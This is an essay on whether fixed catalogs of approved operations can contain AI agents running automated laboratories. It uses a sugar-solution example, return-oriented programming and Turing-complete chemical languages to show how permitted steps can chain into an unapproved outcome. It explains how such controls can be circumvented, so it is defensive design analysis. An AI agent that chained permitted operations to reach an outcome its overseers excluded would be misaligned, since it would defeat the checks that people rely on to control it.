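# Chaining approved laboratory operations: when a sequence of permitted steps reaches an outcome no single step permits

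## What an approved catalog is and how a sequence can exceed it

An approved catalog is a fixed list of things that an automated laboratory will do on request. An AI system that runs experiments may request anything on the list, in any order, but nothing else. Software engineers call such a list a whitelist. Its entries may be single operations or protocols. An operation is one action that a laboratory can perform on command, such as heating, mixing or measuring. A protocol is a written procedure made of several operations, which somebody has reviewed as a whole.

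People approve the entries in such a list, but the laboratory runs them in sequences, with each entry working on whatever the earlier ones left behind. Approving every entry therefore does not amount to approving every sequence. How much that matters depends on what the entries are and on how a laboratory receives instructions from software.

### Laboratories that take orders from software

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which software chooses the next experiment from the results of earlier ones. King (2026), who helped build the first robot scientists, insists in the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a laboratory is self-driving only if software selects and interprets the experiments that its robots run. Patrick Sisson, in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots work all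 night mixing powders, baking them in ovens and scanning the products with X-rays. Each result is used to choose the next experiment. The robots cannot always reset themselves when a rack jams, so a graduate student may get an alert while asleep.

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. The customer can be an AI system. In the project described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the GPT-5 model designed batches of experiments for plates with 384 small wells, and a cloud laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. The data went back to the model, which designed the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates.

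Ordinary laboratory prose is too imprecise for such orders. King analyzes an instruction from a published yeast procedure to incubate a culture overnight with shaking. A human can fill in the details, but a robot needs to know whether "overnight" means 12 hours or 24, and whether "with shaking" means 20 revolutions per minute or 400. So software has to translate a scientific intention in stages, much as a compiler translates a program, into a list of commands with numerical values, each addressed to a particular machine.

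Commercial cloud laboratories have worked this way for years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* described how Transcriptic, an early provider, turned each step of a procedure into machine-readable code. The company supplied ready-made scripts for standard experiments and helped customers write their own. Older contract laboratories took general directions and had to know what the customer wanted, whereas cloud customers could specify the exact low-level instructions, and the provider did not necessarily know what experiment it was running. Without that knowledge, a provider can evaluate the individual commands but not the experiment as a whole.

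### Menus of protocols and menus of operations

Ginkgo Cloud Lab, the public storefront of the same Ginkgo laboratory, sells both whole protocols and custom ones built from modules. One page lists 14 whole protocols, most with a price and a delivery time. A check on whether a protein can be produced costs $39 per sample, and a plate of fluorescent pixel art costs $25. An AI agent can place the order itself. It requests the list of services, submits a customer's e-mail address, the name of a service and the required inputs, and receives a link to a checkout page. On a different page, customers can compose a custom protocol from "atomic modules".

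Reviewing fourteen protocols for safety is a very different job from reviewing a set of modules. A reviewer can read each protocol from beginning to end and ask what it produces and how that changes with the customer's sample. With modules, the reviewer has no complete procedure to read, only the parts, because the customer decides later how to combine them.

The difference is one of degree, though. If the product of one protocol can be the starting material for another, each protocol acts as a single large operation, and the customer can again chain operations. King notes that cloud laboratories work on samples that customers send in and on materials already in the building. A menu of whole protocols avoids the problem only if nothing that matters carries over from one order to the next.

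*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of single operations in detail. PUDA, short for Physical Unified Device Architecture, is software that connects an AI agent to the instruments of a self-driving laboratory. Engineers wrap each instrument in a driver, a small program that translates commands into a form the instrument can execute. The driver's public functions are the commands the agent may call, and the rest of the driver is hidden from it. PUDA automatically builds the catalog from the names, inputs and descriptions of these functions. Each command performs one clearly defined operation, such as moving to a position, dispensing a volume or taking a measurement.

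An agent using PUDA first lists the machines available to it and reads the commands for each. It then writes a file that puts commands in order, submits the file for validation and runs it. Before any command reaches the hardware, PUDA checks that the command exists and that all required inputs are present, of the right type and within the allowed ranges. The agent can combine commands freely within those checks, but it cannot rewrite the driver during an experiment, so the catalog stays fixed for the whole run. Between experiments, a coding agent may propose a new or altered driver function, which joins the catalog once it passes review.

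Ren and colleagues call the agent's file a protocol, a term that can mislead because the file can run without anyone having read it. PUDA can hold a file until a human approves it, much as coding assistants ask before running a risky command, but laboratories are not required to use this option. Without it, every command in the file still has a reviewed driver function behind it, but the agent chooses the order and quantities. Ren and colleagues write that PUDA does not certify chemical safety or guarantee that every possible command is safe. They leave that to range checks in the drivers, physical interlocks, laboratory procedure and human approval.

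The operations can be smaller still. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened its Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories in August 2026. Its drivers reduce each device to commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature), with safety limits for each device. An agent can combine these commands across several instruments and save the sequence as code. In one test, Claude nudged a laser, watched through a camera where the beam went, and repeated this until it had worked out the adjustment. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser as a single command, which nobody had put on a list. A sequence that an agent has saved and named looks like an operation from outside, so a reviewer who counts operations should ask where each one came from.

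### The case for a catalog

The main argument for giving an AI experimenter a catalog is that it reduces how much the system has to be trusted. A system with open-ended access to a laboratory can do whatever the hardware can do, so whoever grants the access has to rely on the system's competence and goals, neither of which is easy to verify. The hope is that a system that picks from a list needs much less trust, because the worst it can do is the worst thing on the list.

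*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the same idea much further. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that only builds theories of the world and computes the probabilities of answers to questions. Such a system has no goals and no means of pursuing any. A catalog is a weaker restriction, because the system still acts and may still plan, but it can act only by choosing from the approved operations.

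Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who develops AI tools for laboratories, told GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, that he recommends adding a line to the system's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a sensible policy, but it still depends on the model following the instruction. A catalog puts the rule into the laboratory's own software, which applies it whether or not the model follows instructions.

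The best evidence that the arrangement can work on real equipment comes from a Toronto study, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent directed an instrument that separates chemical mixtures and identifies their components. Before the agent could start, a researcher approved the goal of the campaign, the measurement method, the number of injections and the volume of each, and the wells that the agent might sample. Within those limits, the agent chose what to measure and interpreted the results. Every request it made to the instrument passed through software that could refuse it. At one point the agent worked for eight hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analyzing 16 results.

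The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Most of the 12 appear to be routine queue management. Three were repeats of an identical call, three requested wells already in the queue, and others came when an instrument was busy or the queue was full. In one of the other cases, the software stopped the agent from injecting a sample before the researcher had enabled it to act. No request used an unapproved method, and the agent never exceeded its budget.

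This is good evidence that a laboratory can enforce a list, but weak evidence about sequences, because the agent only took measurements. Humans had prepared the plate, and drawing a small sample from one well doesn't affect the contents of the next. Liu and colleagues want to extend the workflow to sample preparation, which they say would test whether the safeguards still hold. They also point out that the software controls which actions reach the instrument but doesn't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. The limits could also be changed without going through the approval step. When the researcher wanted to increase the number of injections from 20 to 30, the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database.

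### The worry that a catalog makes for poor science

One objection to approved catalogs is that they list only the kinds of experiments people have already done. King observes that existing AI scientists draw their actions from a "small, stereotyped and human-defined vocabulary", and this was true of his own robots. Adam, which studied yeast genes, could choose among growth experiments of one type, and Eve, which searched for drugs, could choose compounds and test conditions. In both cases, humans had decided beforehand what counted as an action or a measurement. King argues that a true AI scientist must be able to invent a new intervention or measurement when the old vocabulary runs out. Telescopes and DNA sequencers, for example, made measurements that no earlier catalog would have included.

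Some companies are pursuing that ambition. Lila Sciences, a start-up that trains AI for scientific reasoning, has set up its laboratory for open-ended experimentation instead of fixed tracks. In Scientific American, one of its executives compared the result to jazz improvisation, and Andrew Beam, its chief technology officer, argued that a shortage of intelligence, not throughput, holds back the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes. If Beam is right, running an approved experiment a million times will not produce those discoveries.

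The complaint is weaker than it sounds for a large class of work. GPT-5's 36,000 reactions were all variations on one kind of experiment, mixing ingredients in wells and measuring how much of a single protein came out, and strict software checks rejected any design the robots could not carry out. Within these limits, the model cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 percent compared with the best earlier result. Optimization seems to work quite well with a short menu. But OpenAI also reports that people had to step in to improve the protocol and handle the reagents, which the menu did not cover.

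The complaint is a strong one when researchers want to invent new experiments, and the natural response is to offer small operations that they can combine freely. Work on programmable chemistry has shown that a few dozen general-purpose steps can express a great many procedures that nobody thought to list. But such a catalog is useful because it permits combinations its designers did not foresee, and nobody has reviewed those combinations.

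### State, and the sugar-solution laboratory

A combination of steps can go wrong when no single step does, because the result of an operation depends on the state of the laboratory. The state is everything about the laboratory that affects what the next operation does, including the materials, their amounts and temperatures, the instrument settings, and the stored data. Each operation takes the laboratory from one state to another, so the same operation can have quite different results at different times, and any test of it is a test from one particular state.

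Limits on individual devices do little to stop a sequence of permitted steps from exceeding what was approved. The blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* illustrates this with a trial of the Model Hardware Standard at Carnegie Mellon University, in which an agent measured how a dye's signal changed with its concentration. The agent judged the first curve too poor to accept, discarded the plate and ran a new one with the top concentration cut from 200 to 100 micrograms per milliliter, all without human input. The team had designed the workflow to allow this, and an expert would probably have done the same. But a rule that keeps each device within its operating range does not determine whether an agent may use up a sample or change the terms of an experiment.

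King writes that an AI system may "combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence", but gives no example. A harmless example needs only sugar, water, a few 100 mL vessels and a catalog of four operations.

- Prepare fills an empty vessel with 100 mL of sugar solution at 50 grams per liter (g/L).
- Concentrate evaporates half the volume in a vessel. It needs at least 40 mL to start with.
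- Combine pours the whole of one vessel into another, provided that the total comes to no more than 100 mL.
- Discard empties a vessel.

Suppose the reviewers of this catalog want to prevent any solution stronger than 300 g/L, which they call the excluded outcome. They review the operations one at a time. Prepare makes a 50 g/L sugar solution. Combine and Discard add no sugar and remove no water. Concentrate is the only operation that makes a solution stronger, so the reviewers test it on fresh stock, and it turns 100 mL at 50 g/L into 50 mL at 100 g/L. They approve the catalog because the result is only a third of the 300 g/L limit.

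A more careful reviewer might run Concentrate again on the same vessel. The 50 mL becomes 25 mL at 200 g/L, and there it stops, because 25 mL is below the minimum. With one vessel the limit holds comfortably. With two it does not:

| Step | Operation | Vessel A | Vessel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare A | 100 mL at 50 g/L | empty |
| 2 | Prepare B | 100 mL at 50 g/L | 100 mL at 50 g/L |
| 3 | Concentrate A | 50 mL at 100 g/L | 100 mL at 50 g/L |
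| 4 | Concentrate B | 50 mL at 100 g/L | 50 mL at 100 g/L |
| 5 | Combine B into A | 100 mL at 100 g/L | empty |
| 6 | Concentrate A | 50 mL at 200 g/L | empty |
| 7 | Concentrate A | 25 mL at 400 g/L | empty |

Each preparation puts 5 grams of sugar into a vessel, evaporation removes only water, and after step 7 all 10 grams are in 25 mL. Every step met its conditions. A validator like PUDA's, which checks the name, inputs, types and ranges of each command, would pass all seven unless an engineer had written a rule about concentration into a driver. The reviewers understandably missed this sequence, because four operations can fill seven places in 16,384 ways, even before counting the choice of vessel for each one. Many of those orderings are impossible, and most of the rest are uninteresting. A systematic search can prove that this sequence is the shortest one that reaches the excluded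 outcome.

The reviewers correctly measured 100 g/L after Concentrate, but they read too much into that result. Concentrate doubles the concentration of whatever solution is in the vessel. Only the 40 mL minimum limited this doubling, and it did so indirectly, by stopping work on a vessel that had run low. Combine gets around that limit by topping up a low vessel with liquid that is already concentrated, so that evaporation can begin again. But mixing two solutions never produces one more concentrated than the stronger of the two, so a reviewer looking for the dangerous operation in this catalog would probably have cleared Combine first.

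## How far a small set of operations can reach

In the sugar example, four operations and two vessels were enough to get past the catalog's limit. Real catalogs are longer, and the people who write them need some idea of what a given set of operations can achieve. The oldest answer comes from computer security, where a set of harmless code fragments can be enough to perform any computation. Chemists at the University of Glasgow have proved a similar-sounding result about laboratories, although laboratories have limits that computers don't.

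### Trusted code in an order nobody intended

Attackers once took over computers mainly by putting their own code in the data they sent to a program, then getting the processor to run it. Makers of chips and operating systems responded by marking memory as either writable or executable, never both, so that the processor would not run anything an attacker had written. This amounts to a whitelist, because the processor runs only code the owner has already installed.

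Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues (2008) showed in *Return-Oriented Programming* that they could build any computation they liked out of what they called "known-good" code. This disproved the defense's assumption that keeping out malicious code also keeps out malicious computation.

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that an attacker can perform any computation with "gadgets", which are units built from short fragments of code already present in one common library. Programs consist of routines, and a routine normally ends with a "return" instruction, which sends the processor to an address read from a list in memory. An attacker who has already found a way to alter that list can make the processor run the last few instructions of one routine, then the last few of another, and so on. Each fragment does something trivial, such as copying a number or adding two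 numbers.

Earlier attacks of this kind called whole library functions, and developers had begun to remove the functions that attackers found most useful. Shacham's method calls no functions, so removing them does not stop it. Removing the one operation that looks dangerous from a laboratory's catalog could fail in the same way if the remaining operations could together reproduce its effect.

Shacham's result relied on a quirk of x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. An x86 processor can start reading in the middle of an instruction and find a different instruction that nobody wrote. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues (2012) showed in *Return-Oriented Programming* that this quirk isn't necessary by also building a complete set of gadgets on SPARC, a very different processor design. They wrote a compiler that translates programs from a general-purpose language into chains of gadgets, so programmers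 need not think about fragments.

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, an internal state and a table of rules. For example, a rule might make the machine write 1, move right and switch to state B when it is in state A and reads 0. With the right table, a Turing machine can compute anything that a computer can. The usual way to prove that a system is Turing-complete is to show that it can imitate any Turing machine.

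The laboratory is the easier target in one respect, because an agent working from a catalog is meant to choose the order of operations, whereas a software attacker must first find a flaw before choosing the order of code fragments. But Shacham could search a large body of code for useful fragments, and a catalog may have only a few dozen entries.

### States that nobody designed

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gives the most careful account of what happens when trusted code acts on states its programmers never considered.

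Dullien starts from the machine the programmer has in mind, which consists of a set of states and the transitions that inputs trigger between them. The programmer writes software that imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, which can be in vastly more states than the intended machine. Some of the computer's states correspond to intended ones. Others are transitory, meaning the computer is partway between two intended states and will reach the second whatever anyone does next. Dullien calls all the rest weird states.

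A programming mistake, a hardware fault or a corrupted copy of the program can put a computer into a weird state, one the program was not meant to reach. The software keeps responding to inputs, but code written to turn one valid state into another now turns one invalid state into another. The result is called a weird machine. Each input works as an instruction to this machine, which nobody designed, and nobody knows in advance how many states it has or how much it can compute.

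A single wrong number can put the sugar laboratory in a state its designers never imagined. Suppose an agent with one vessel runs Concentrate twice, leaving 25 mL at 200 g/L, but a lost update leaves the volume in the database at 50 mL. The check for 40 mL uses the database value, so it passes. Concentrate then works as designed and evaporates half of the actual 25 mL, leaving 12.5 mL at 400 g/L. This exceeds the 300 g/L limit, which had seemed impossible to exceed with one vessel.

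The seven-step sequence with two vessels differs because no fault occurred in it. Whether it passed through a weird state depends on whose intended machine we use. The catalog as written allows a vessel to hold 100 mL at 100 g/L, so by that standard the state was normal. The reviewers, however, had pictured Concentrate working on fresh stock, and their picture did not include a full vessel of already concentrated solution. I think the catalog's standard is more useful to a catalog author, because it correctly places the mistake in the specification, which the laboratory carried out as written. Better engineering would fix the database error but would not prevent this sequence.

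*The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018), by the software security firm Trail of Bits, calls such a mistake a "loose contract". A piece of code has a loose contract if it accepts more starting conditions than its purpose requires, and so allows state changes that nobody wanted. Concentrate has one because it accepts any solution of at least 40 mL.

Dullien also shows that whether a system is safe can depend on the details of its implementation. His example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. He writes one version that keeps the pairs in a plain row of slots and another that uses linked lists, in which each record also holds the address of the next one. He imagines an attacker who can pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of its memory, apart from a few protected cells.

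An attacker who flips one bit in the version that uses linked lists can obtain somebody else's secret. Dullien proves that a one-bit flip gives no real advantage against the version that uses a plain row, because an ordinary user could achieve the same thing with at most 10,000 extra requests. Both versions follow the same specification and always run their code in the intended order, so a defense that only enforces that order would not have protected the linked-list version.

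The difference probably arises because some values in a linked list determine where the program looks next. If one of those is wrong, every later step acts on the wrong data. Laboratories have values like this too. A database that maps sample names to plate positions determines which liquid every later operation uses, so an error in the map does more damage than an error in a recorded color.

Dullien concludes that proving a complex system safe is extremely hard and that experts who judge by eye are often wrong, but that some designs do permit a proof. Security researchers at Dartmouth advise protocol designers to use simple languages for the commands a system accepts, because above a certain level of complexity, unexpected computation is hard, and perhaps impossible, to eliminate.

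### A chemical language that can compute anything

Leroy Cronin's group in Glasgow has instead made its command language more powerful. The group builds the Chemputer, an automated synthesis machine, and XDL, a language for describing what such machines should do. An XDL file lists steps such as Add, Heat, Stir and Wait without naming particular hardware. Software then maps each step onto the equipment a laboratory has.

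Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* that XDL was not yet a programming language in 2024. It could repeat a step until a sensor reading crossed a threshold, but it could not choose between two courses of action. For example, it could not express an instruction to add an extra reagent only if the mixture turned red.

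Gahler and colleagues made two additions. The first is a Measure step, which compares a sensor reading with a value and stores the result, true or false, under a name. The second is what programmers call conditional execution. Any later step can carry a condition built from these stored results, and it runs only if the condition is true.

The proof that the extended language is Turing-complete has to show that XDL and a Turing machine can simulate each other. It is easy to show that a Turing machine can simulate XDL, since an ordinary computer can already simulate an XDL procedure and a Turing machine can simulate an ordinary computer. The proof that XDL can simulate a Turing machine uses one built out of vials.

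A row of eight vials served as the tape. Each vial could be empty or hold an orange, blue or green solution, which gave an alphabet of four symbols. In a second row of eight, a single orange vial marked the position of the head, and two more vials encoded the internal state. In each cycle a camera read the colors, XDL's conditions selected the matching rule, and the pumps refilled the tape vial, moved the marker and updated the state. The cycle repeated until the machine reached its halting state.

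The group ran two classic exercises on it. The first was the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the most ones a machine with a given number of states can write on a blank tape before it halts. The three-state machine left six orange vials in a row, each representing a one, and six is the most that three states allow. For the second exercise, a program added 5 and 3 in binary and got 8.

The rig computed very slowly, by moving colored solutions around, but it proves that XDL can express any decision procedure. The result doesn't show what XDL can make, because the rig consisted of pumps, valves, vials and a camera, with no reactor.

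The first version of the paper nevertheless concluded that the Chemputer can make any molecule with a known synthesis pathway. Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2026) were more careful in the version published in *JACS Au*, where they write that the machine can in principle execute any known pathway that XDL can express, provided that the operations are within safe limits and the hardware is available.

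Because XDL is Turing-complete, no general method can establish that an arbitrary program will never do a particular thing. If a program does do it, a reviewer can run the program and eventually see it happen, but a safety reviewer nearly always needs to know that it will never happen. The 2026 version notes that chemical reactions run down by themselves and that supervising software can impose time-outs. These limits make it much easier in practice to know that a procedure will end, but they help less in knowing what it passes through before then.

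Adding conditional execution to a catalog would not make any new state reachable if every operation had perfectly predictable effects. Any run of a conditional program carries out a particular sequence of operations, and an agent free to request any sequence could have requested that one directly.

Adding conditions to a procedure makes it more reliable. An evaporation step meant to remove half the liquid will remove a little more or less, so a procedure that measures and adjusts will hit a target that one without measurement hits only by luck. The benefit is real in chemistry, where Rauschen, Ayme and colleagues (2025), in *A programmable modular robot for the synthesis of molecular machines*, contrast conventional platforms that follow one fixed path with their own, which branches to explore alternative routes.

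Leaving conditions out of the language makes each file easier to review, but it does not reduce the set of outcomes an AI agent can reach if the agent sees its results. The agent can read a measurement and submit a different file next time, as GPT-5 did between its rounds of protein experiments.

### The universal synthesis theorem

*Chemputer and Chemputation* (Cronin, Pagel and Sharma, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that a suitably equipped chemputer can make any stable molecule that can exist in isolation. Cronin, Pagel and Sharma (2026) published the full argument in the journal PNAS. If the argument applied to every catalog of basic operations, no catalog would be safe.

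The argument reduces all laboratory work to four primitives: add matter, subtract matter, add energy and subtract energy. To dry a material, for example, the machine adds energy by heating it and then subtracts matter by removing the water. The machine's tape is a row of vessels, and its head applies the primitives to one vessel at a time.

The sugar catalog already has three of the four primitives. Prepare adds matter, Discard subtracts it, Combine does both in turn, and Concentrate is drying that stops early. Installing a refrigerator would complete the set, but the laboratory would still make only sugar water. So the primitives alone don't make the chemputer universal, and we have to look at the other conditions.

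The central statement of the theorem is roughly this:

Every target *c* in *C* can be reached with some choice of reagents *R*₀ ⊆ *R*, process conditions *P* and catalysts *K* for which σ(*R*₀, …, *R*ₙ) = *c* and *N*(*c*) ≥ *N*min(*c*).

Here *C* is the set of target molecules, *R* is the set of available reagents and σ is a finite sequence of transformations. *N*(*c*) is the number of copies the machine makes, and *N*min(*c*) is the smallest number a chemist needs to confirm that the molecule is there.

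The first condition in the 2024 abstract is a "finite, but extensible" set of reagents, catalysts and process conditions. The set is limited at any moment, but someone may add to it.

The hardware must also be suitable. Cronin and colleagues assume equipment that can rearrange itself for each synthesis, together with a compiler that turns a synthesis plan into an arrangement of reactors, pumps and sensors. The machine has a finite number of vessels but may empty and reuse them.

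The last condition is error correction. Sensors have to check each step, and the machine has to repair or repeat whatever went wrong. The accuracy each step needs depends on the molecule's complexity, which the group measures by its assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps that can build the molecule from its basic parts if anything already built can be reused. For example, building "banana" one letter at a time takes five joins, but making "na" once and reusing it takes only four. With an error rate of ε per step and an assembly index of *a*, the required number of copies, *N*min, is φ/(1 − ε)^*a*, where φ is the number of flawless copies an instrument needs, typically between a million and a hundred million. *N*min grows exponentially with complexity unless error correction keeps ε small.

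I think the theorem proves rather less than its title suggests. The definition of a target molecule includes the requirement that it be "accessible by chemputation", and the first lemma, that a finite sequence exists for every target, follows from that definition. The main proof then works by induction. It assumes that the machine can make everything of complexity *k*, and that any molecule of complexity *k* + 1 has a simpler precursor and a reaction that converts the precursor into the target. But a chemist would want to know whether such a reaction exists using the available chemicals, and the proof assumes that it does.

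The remaining claim is that a machine with the right supplies, hardware and error correction can run any synthesis that exists. That is a reasonable goal for a shared programming standard. Cronin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows all the reactions of complex organic and biological chemistry, that self-rearranging hardware is hard to design, and that errors compound over many steps. They say much of the error correction has yet to be built, although their group has demonstrated a version with inline sensors.

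Researchers checked the framework against 117 synthesis routes that their platforms had already run. Every step in these routes fell into one of a finite number of categories. The number of XDL steps grew roughly in line with the number of chemical reactions, and two single-reaction syntheses needed 13 and 18 steps. The experiments lasted from about five and a half hours to more than 62, at temperatures from −45 to 140 °C.

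This is decent evidence that a small set of operations can describe a lot of chemistry, but it does not test universality. The group chose popular reactions, and every route had already run on its machines, so the sample excluded any molecule that the Chemputer could not make.

### What a fixed shelf prevents

A set of operations that can carry out any computation cannot necessarily make any substance. The vial computer can run any program that fits on its tape, but its vials will only ever contain orange, blue or green solution, or nothing. The sugar catalog has no conditions or loops, so it is not Turing-complete, yet it reached the outcome that its reviewers meant to exclude. Turing-completeness is therefore a poor test of whether a catalog is safe.

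A laboratory can only transform the materials it has, whereas a computer can write any symbol into any cell of its memory, so controlling the order of its instructions also controls the memory's contents. The synthesis theorem includes conservation of matter among its axioms, and no sequence of the four sugar operations can produce salt.

A small set of operations can make many different products if the operations can join things together repeatedly. For example, a machine that joins four kinds of building block into chains can make more than a million different chains of length ten. Cronin and colleagues compare peptide and DNA synthesizers to an abacus, because each does one kind of job that its hardware fixes in advance, but an abacus can still represent a great many numbers. A catalog author therefore has to check separately for repeated joining, because the number of operations alone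 doesn't determine how far they restrict the products.

For a catalog author, "extensible" is the most important word in the theorem. With a fixed shelf, the theorem covers only the molecules that shelf can produce, which may be very few. It covers far more if someone can extend the shelf whenever a target requires it, but then the catalog is no longer fixed. Saying that every molecule has some shelf that suffices is much weaker than saying that one shelf suffices for every molecule, and only the stronger claim would, if true, mean that safe catalogs are hopeless.

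So in practice, a catalog's reach depends on who can add materials or hardware functions. Some laboratories accept samples from customers, and each sample is a reagent that nobody chose when writing the catalog. An agent that may order supplies can add to the stock itself. A newly approved driver function extends what the hardware can do, and its reviewers would have to consider it together with everything already in the catalog. Any of these additions can increase the catalog's reach, even if its printed entries stay the same for years.

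Material also runs out, whereas software can copy data as often as needed. The seven-step sugar sequence needed two Prepares, or 10 grams of sugar. With stock for only one, the agent can never get past 200 g/L, but with unlimited stock it can go beyond 400. Filling vessel B again, concentrating it twice, pouring it into A and concentrating A gives 25 mL at 600 g/L. On paper, each further round of these five steps adds another 200 g/L, though in a real vessel the sugar would eventually stop dissolving. Every round uses another 5 grams, so limiting the stock limits the concentration the agent can reach. The library that Shacham studied had no such protection, because running a fragment does not use it up.

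Mistakes are also harder to recover from in a laboratory. An attacker whose chain of gadgets fails can often start again, but evaporated water and discarded samples are gone, and small losses accumulate in any long procedure. Error correction weakens this protection because it exists to let long sequences succeed. Simulation weakens it too, because an agent with a good simulation can look for a sequence without using any material, just as Shacham found fragments by analyzing code. XDL has a simulation mode that chemists use for final checks before a run, and it would also work for this kind of search.

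Despite these differences, the core of the analogy with software holds. Approved operations can still combine into something nobody approved, and removing the one that looks dangerous may achieve nothing if others can reproduce its effect.

A fixed stock makes the reviewer's task much easier, because the proof that no general method can rule out an outcome depends on unlimited memory, which a laboratory with a fixed stock lacks. *Computational Complexity of Atomic Chemical Reaction Networks* (2017) analyzes a mathematical model of reacting molecules in which mass is conserved. The number of configurations that such a network can reach is finite, and at most exponential in the size of its description. A computer can always determine whether the network can reach a particular configuration, although for one class of these networks the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method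 is fast in every case. A laboratory as small as the sugar one, with a fixed stock, has so few states that a computer can check them all.

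## Stating the excluded outcomes and describing each operation

Before a computer can check every state of the sugar laboratory, someone has to specify which states are excluded and what each operation does to a state. The reviewers in the example specified the excluded states with their limit of 300 g/L, but they went wrong in describing the operations.

### Why the rule has to be about states

When software permits only actions from an approved catalog, an unapproved experiment has to be defined by its outcome. A definition based on unapproved actions would never apply, because the software blocks those actions, so every log contains only approved ones. For example, every action in the log of the seven-step sugar sequence was approved, but nobody had approved the outcome, 25 mL of solution at 400 g/L.

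It also has to cover every state along the way. After step 7, the agent could prepare a fresh vessel B, concentrate it once and pour its contents into A. Vessel A would then hold 15 grams of sugar in 75 mL, or 200 g/L, and a technician who measured only the final product would find nothing wrong. A catalog therefore prevents the excluded outcomes only if no permitted sequence passes through an excluded state at any point.

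### A list, a threshold or a purpose

The simplest way to state the excluded outcomes is to list forbidden items. For a sugar laboratory, the list might include caramel and rock candy. Anyone can read the list, and software can check each product's name against it. But the 400 g/L solution would pass this check because it has the same name as the harmless stock, "sugar solution". A list also omits anything that nobody had made when the list was written.

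The reviewers' 300 g/L is a threshold that software can check by calculating the concentration from the volume and the grams of sugar, so nobody has to argue about whether a particular state is excluded. Choosing what to measure is harder. A full vessel at 290 g/L is within the limit but holds 29 grams of sugar, almost three times as much as the 25 mL at 400 g/L that exceeds it. Limiting concentration makes sense if the reviewers were worried about strong syrup, but if they were worried about somebody accumulating sugar, they should have limited the total grams across all the vessels.

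The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997, defines them by purpose. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty's lists of chemicals, known as schedules, determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check. A chemical on none of the lists can still be a weapon, so the ban covers chemicals invented after the treaty was written.

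A laboratory's software can apply only part of that test. It can check whether quantities fit a purpose that a person has approved, but it can't determine what a customer or an AI agent intends, and a stated purpose is easy to make up. For example, if the approved purpose is to measure how 50 g/L sugar water bends light, the work doesn't need 25 mL at 400 g/L, whatever explanation the agent gives. The researcher in the Toronto study set limits of this kind by approving a goal together with the number and volume of the injections.

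A catalog author should probably first describe the harm to prevent in words broad enough to cover new cases, and then derive thresholds that software can enforce. A list of known items is still useful because checking it takes almost no effort.

### The American move from lists to outcomes

The United States has made a similar choice in its oversight of dual-use research, which could be used for harm as well as good. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) replaces a 2024 policy and describes itself as a shift away from the "previous list-based approach". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the new rules center on what the research could lead to, rather than on a limited list of pathogens as the earlier rules did.

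The policy names seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful or easier to transmit, changing which hosts it can infect, and bringing back an extinct agent. Federal money may not support research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of the seven if it could also do serious harm to society. Research that might produce such an outcome can go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed it. The 2012 policy had nearly the same seven outcomes but applied them only to 15 listed agents and toxins. The main change is the removal of that list, though a separate federal program still regulates listed agents.

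The policy is not yet fully in operation. Funding agencies had until November 17, 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. A suspension of potentially dangerous work that began in 2025 continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system is in place.

If an excluded outcome is defined broadly, a researcher may not be able to tell in advance whether an experiment falls under it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, warns in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The same report counts 40 projects that remain suspended, about half of them on a slow-spreading, treatable disease. The microbiologists' society ASM complains in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function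 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad categories will impede work on infectious disease. A catalog author can set much more specific thresholds than the government can, because a catalog covers one laboratory with known equipment.

The policy's definition of "has the potential" would be a mistake in a catalog. Research meets the definition if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes anything technically possible but highly unlikely. That is reasonable for a scientist who follows a written plan, but when an agent chooses freely from a catalog, the likelihood depends on what the agent is trying to do. Very few of the 16,384 possible sequences of seven sugar operations lead to 400 g/L, so an agent choosing at random would almost never reach it. An agent that wants a strong solution, perhaps only because it gives a clearer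 reading, can reach it every time. The catalog author therefore has to check whether the state is reachable, however improbable it looks.

### Good runs with bad products

AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. In one demonstration, it stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. James Zou's main warning in a commentary accompanying the AutoDNA paper in Nature was that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*).

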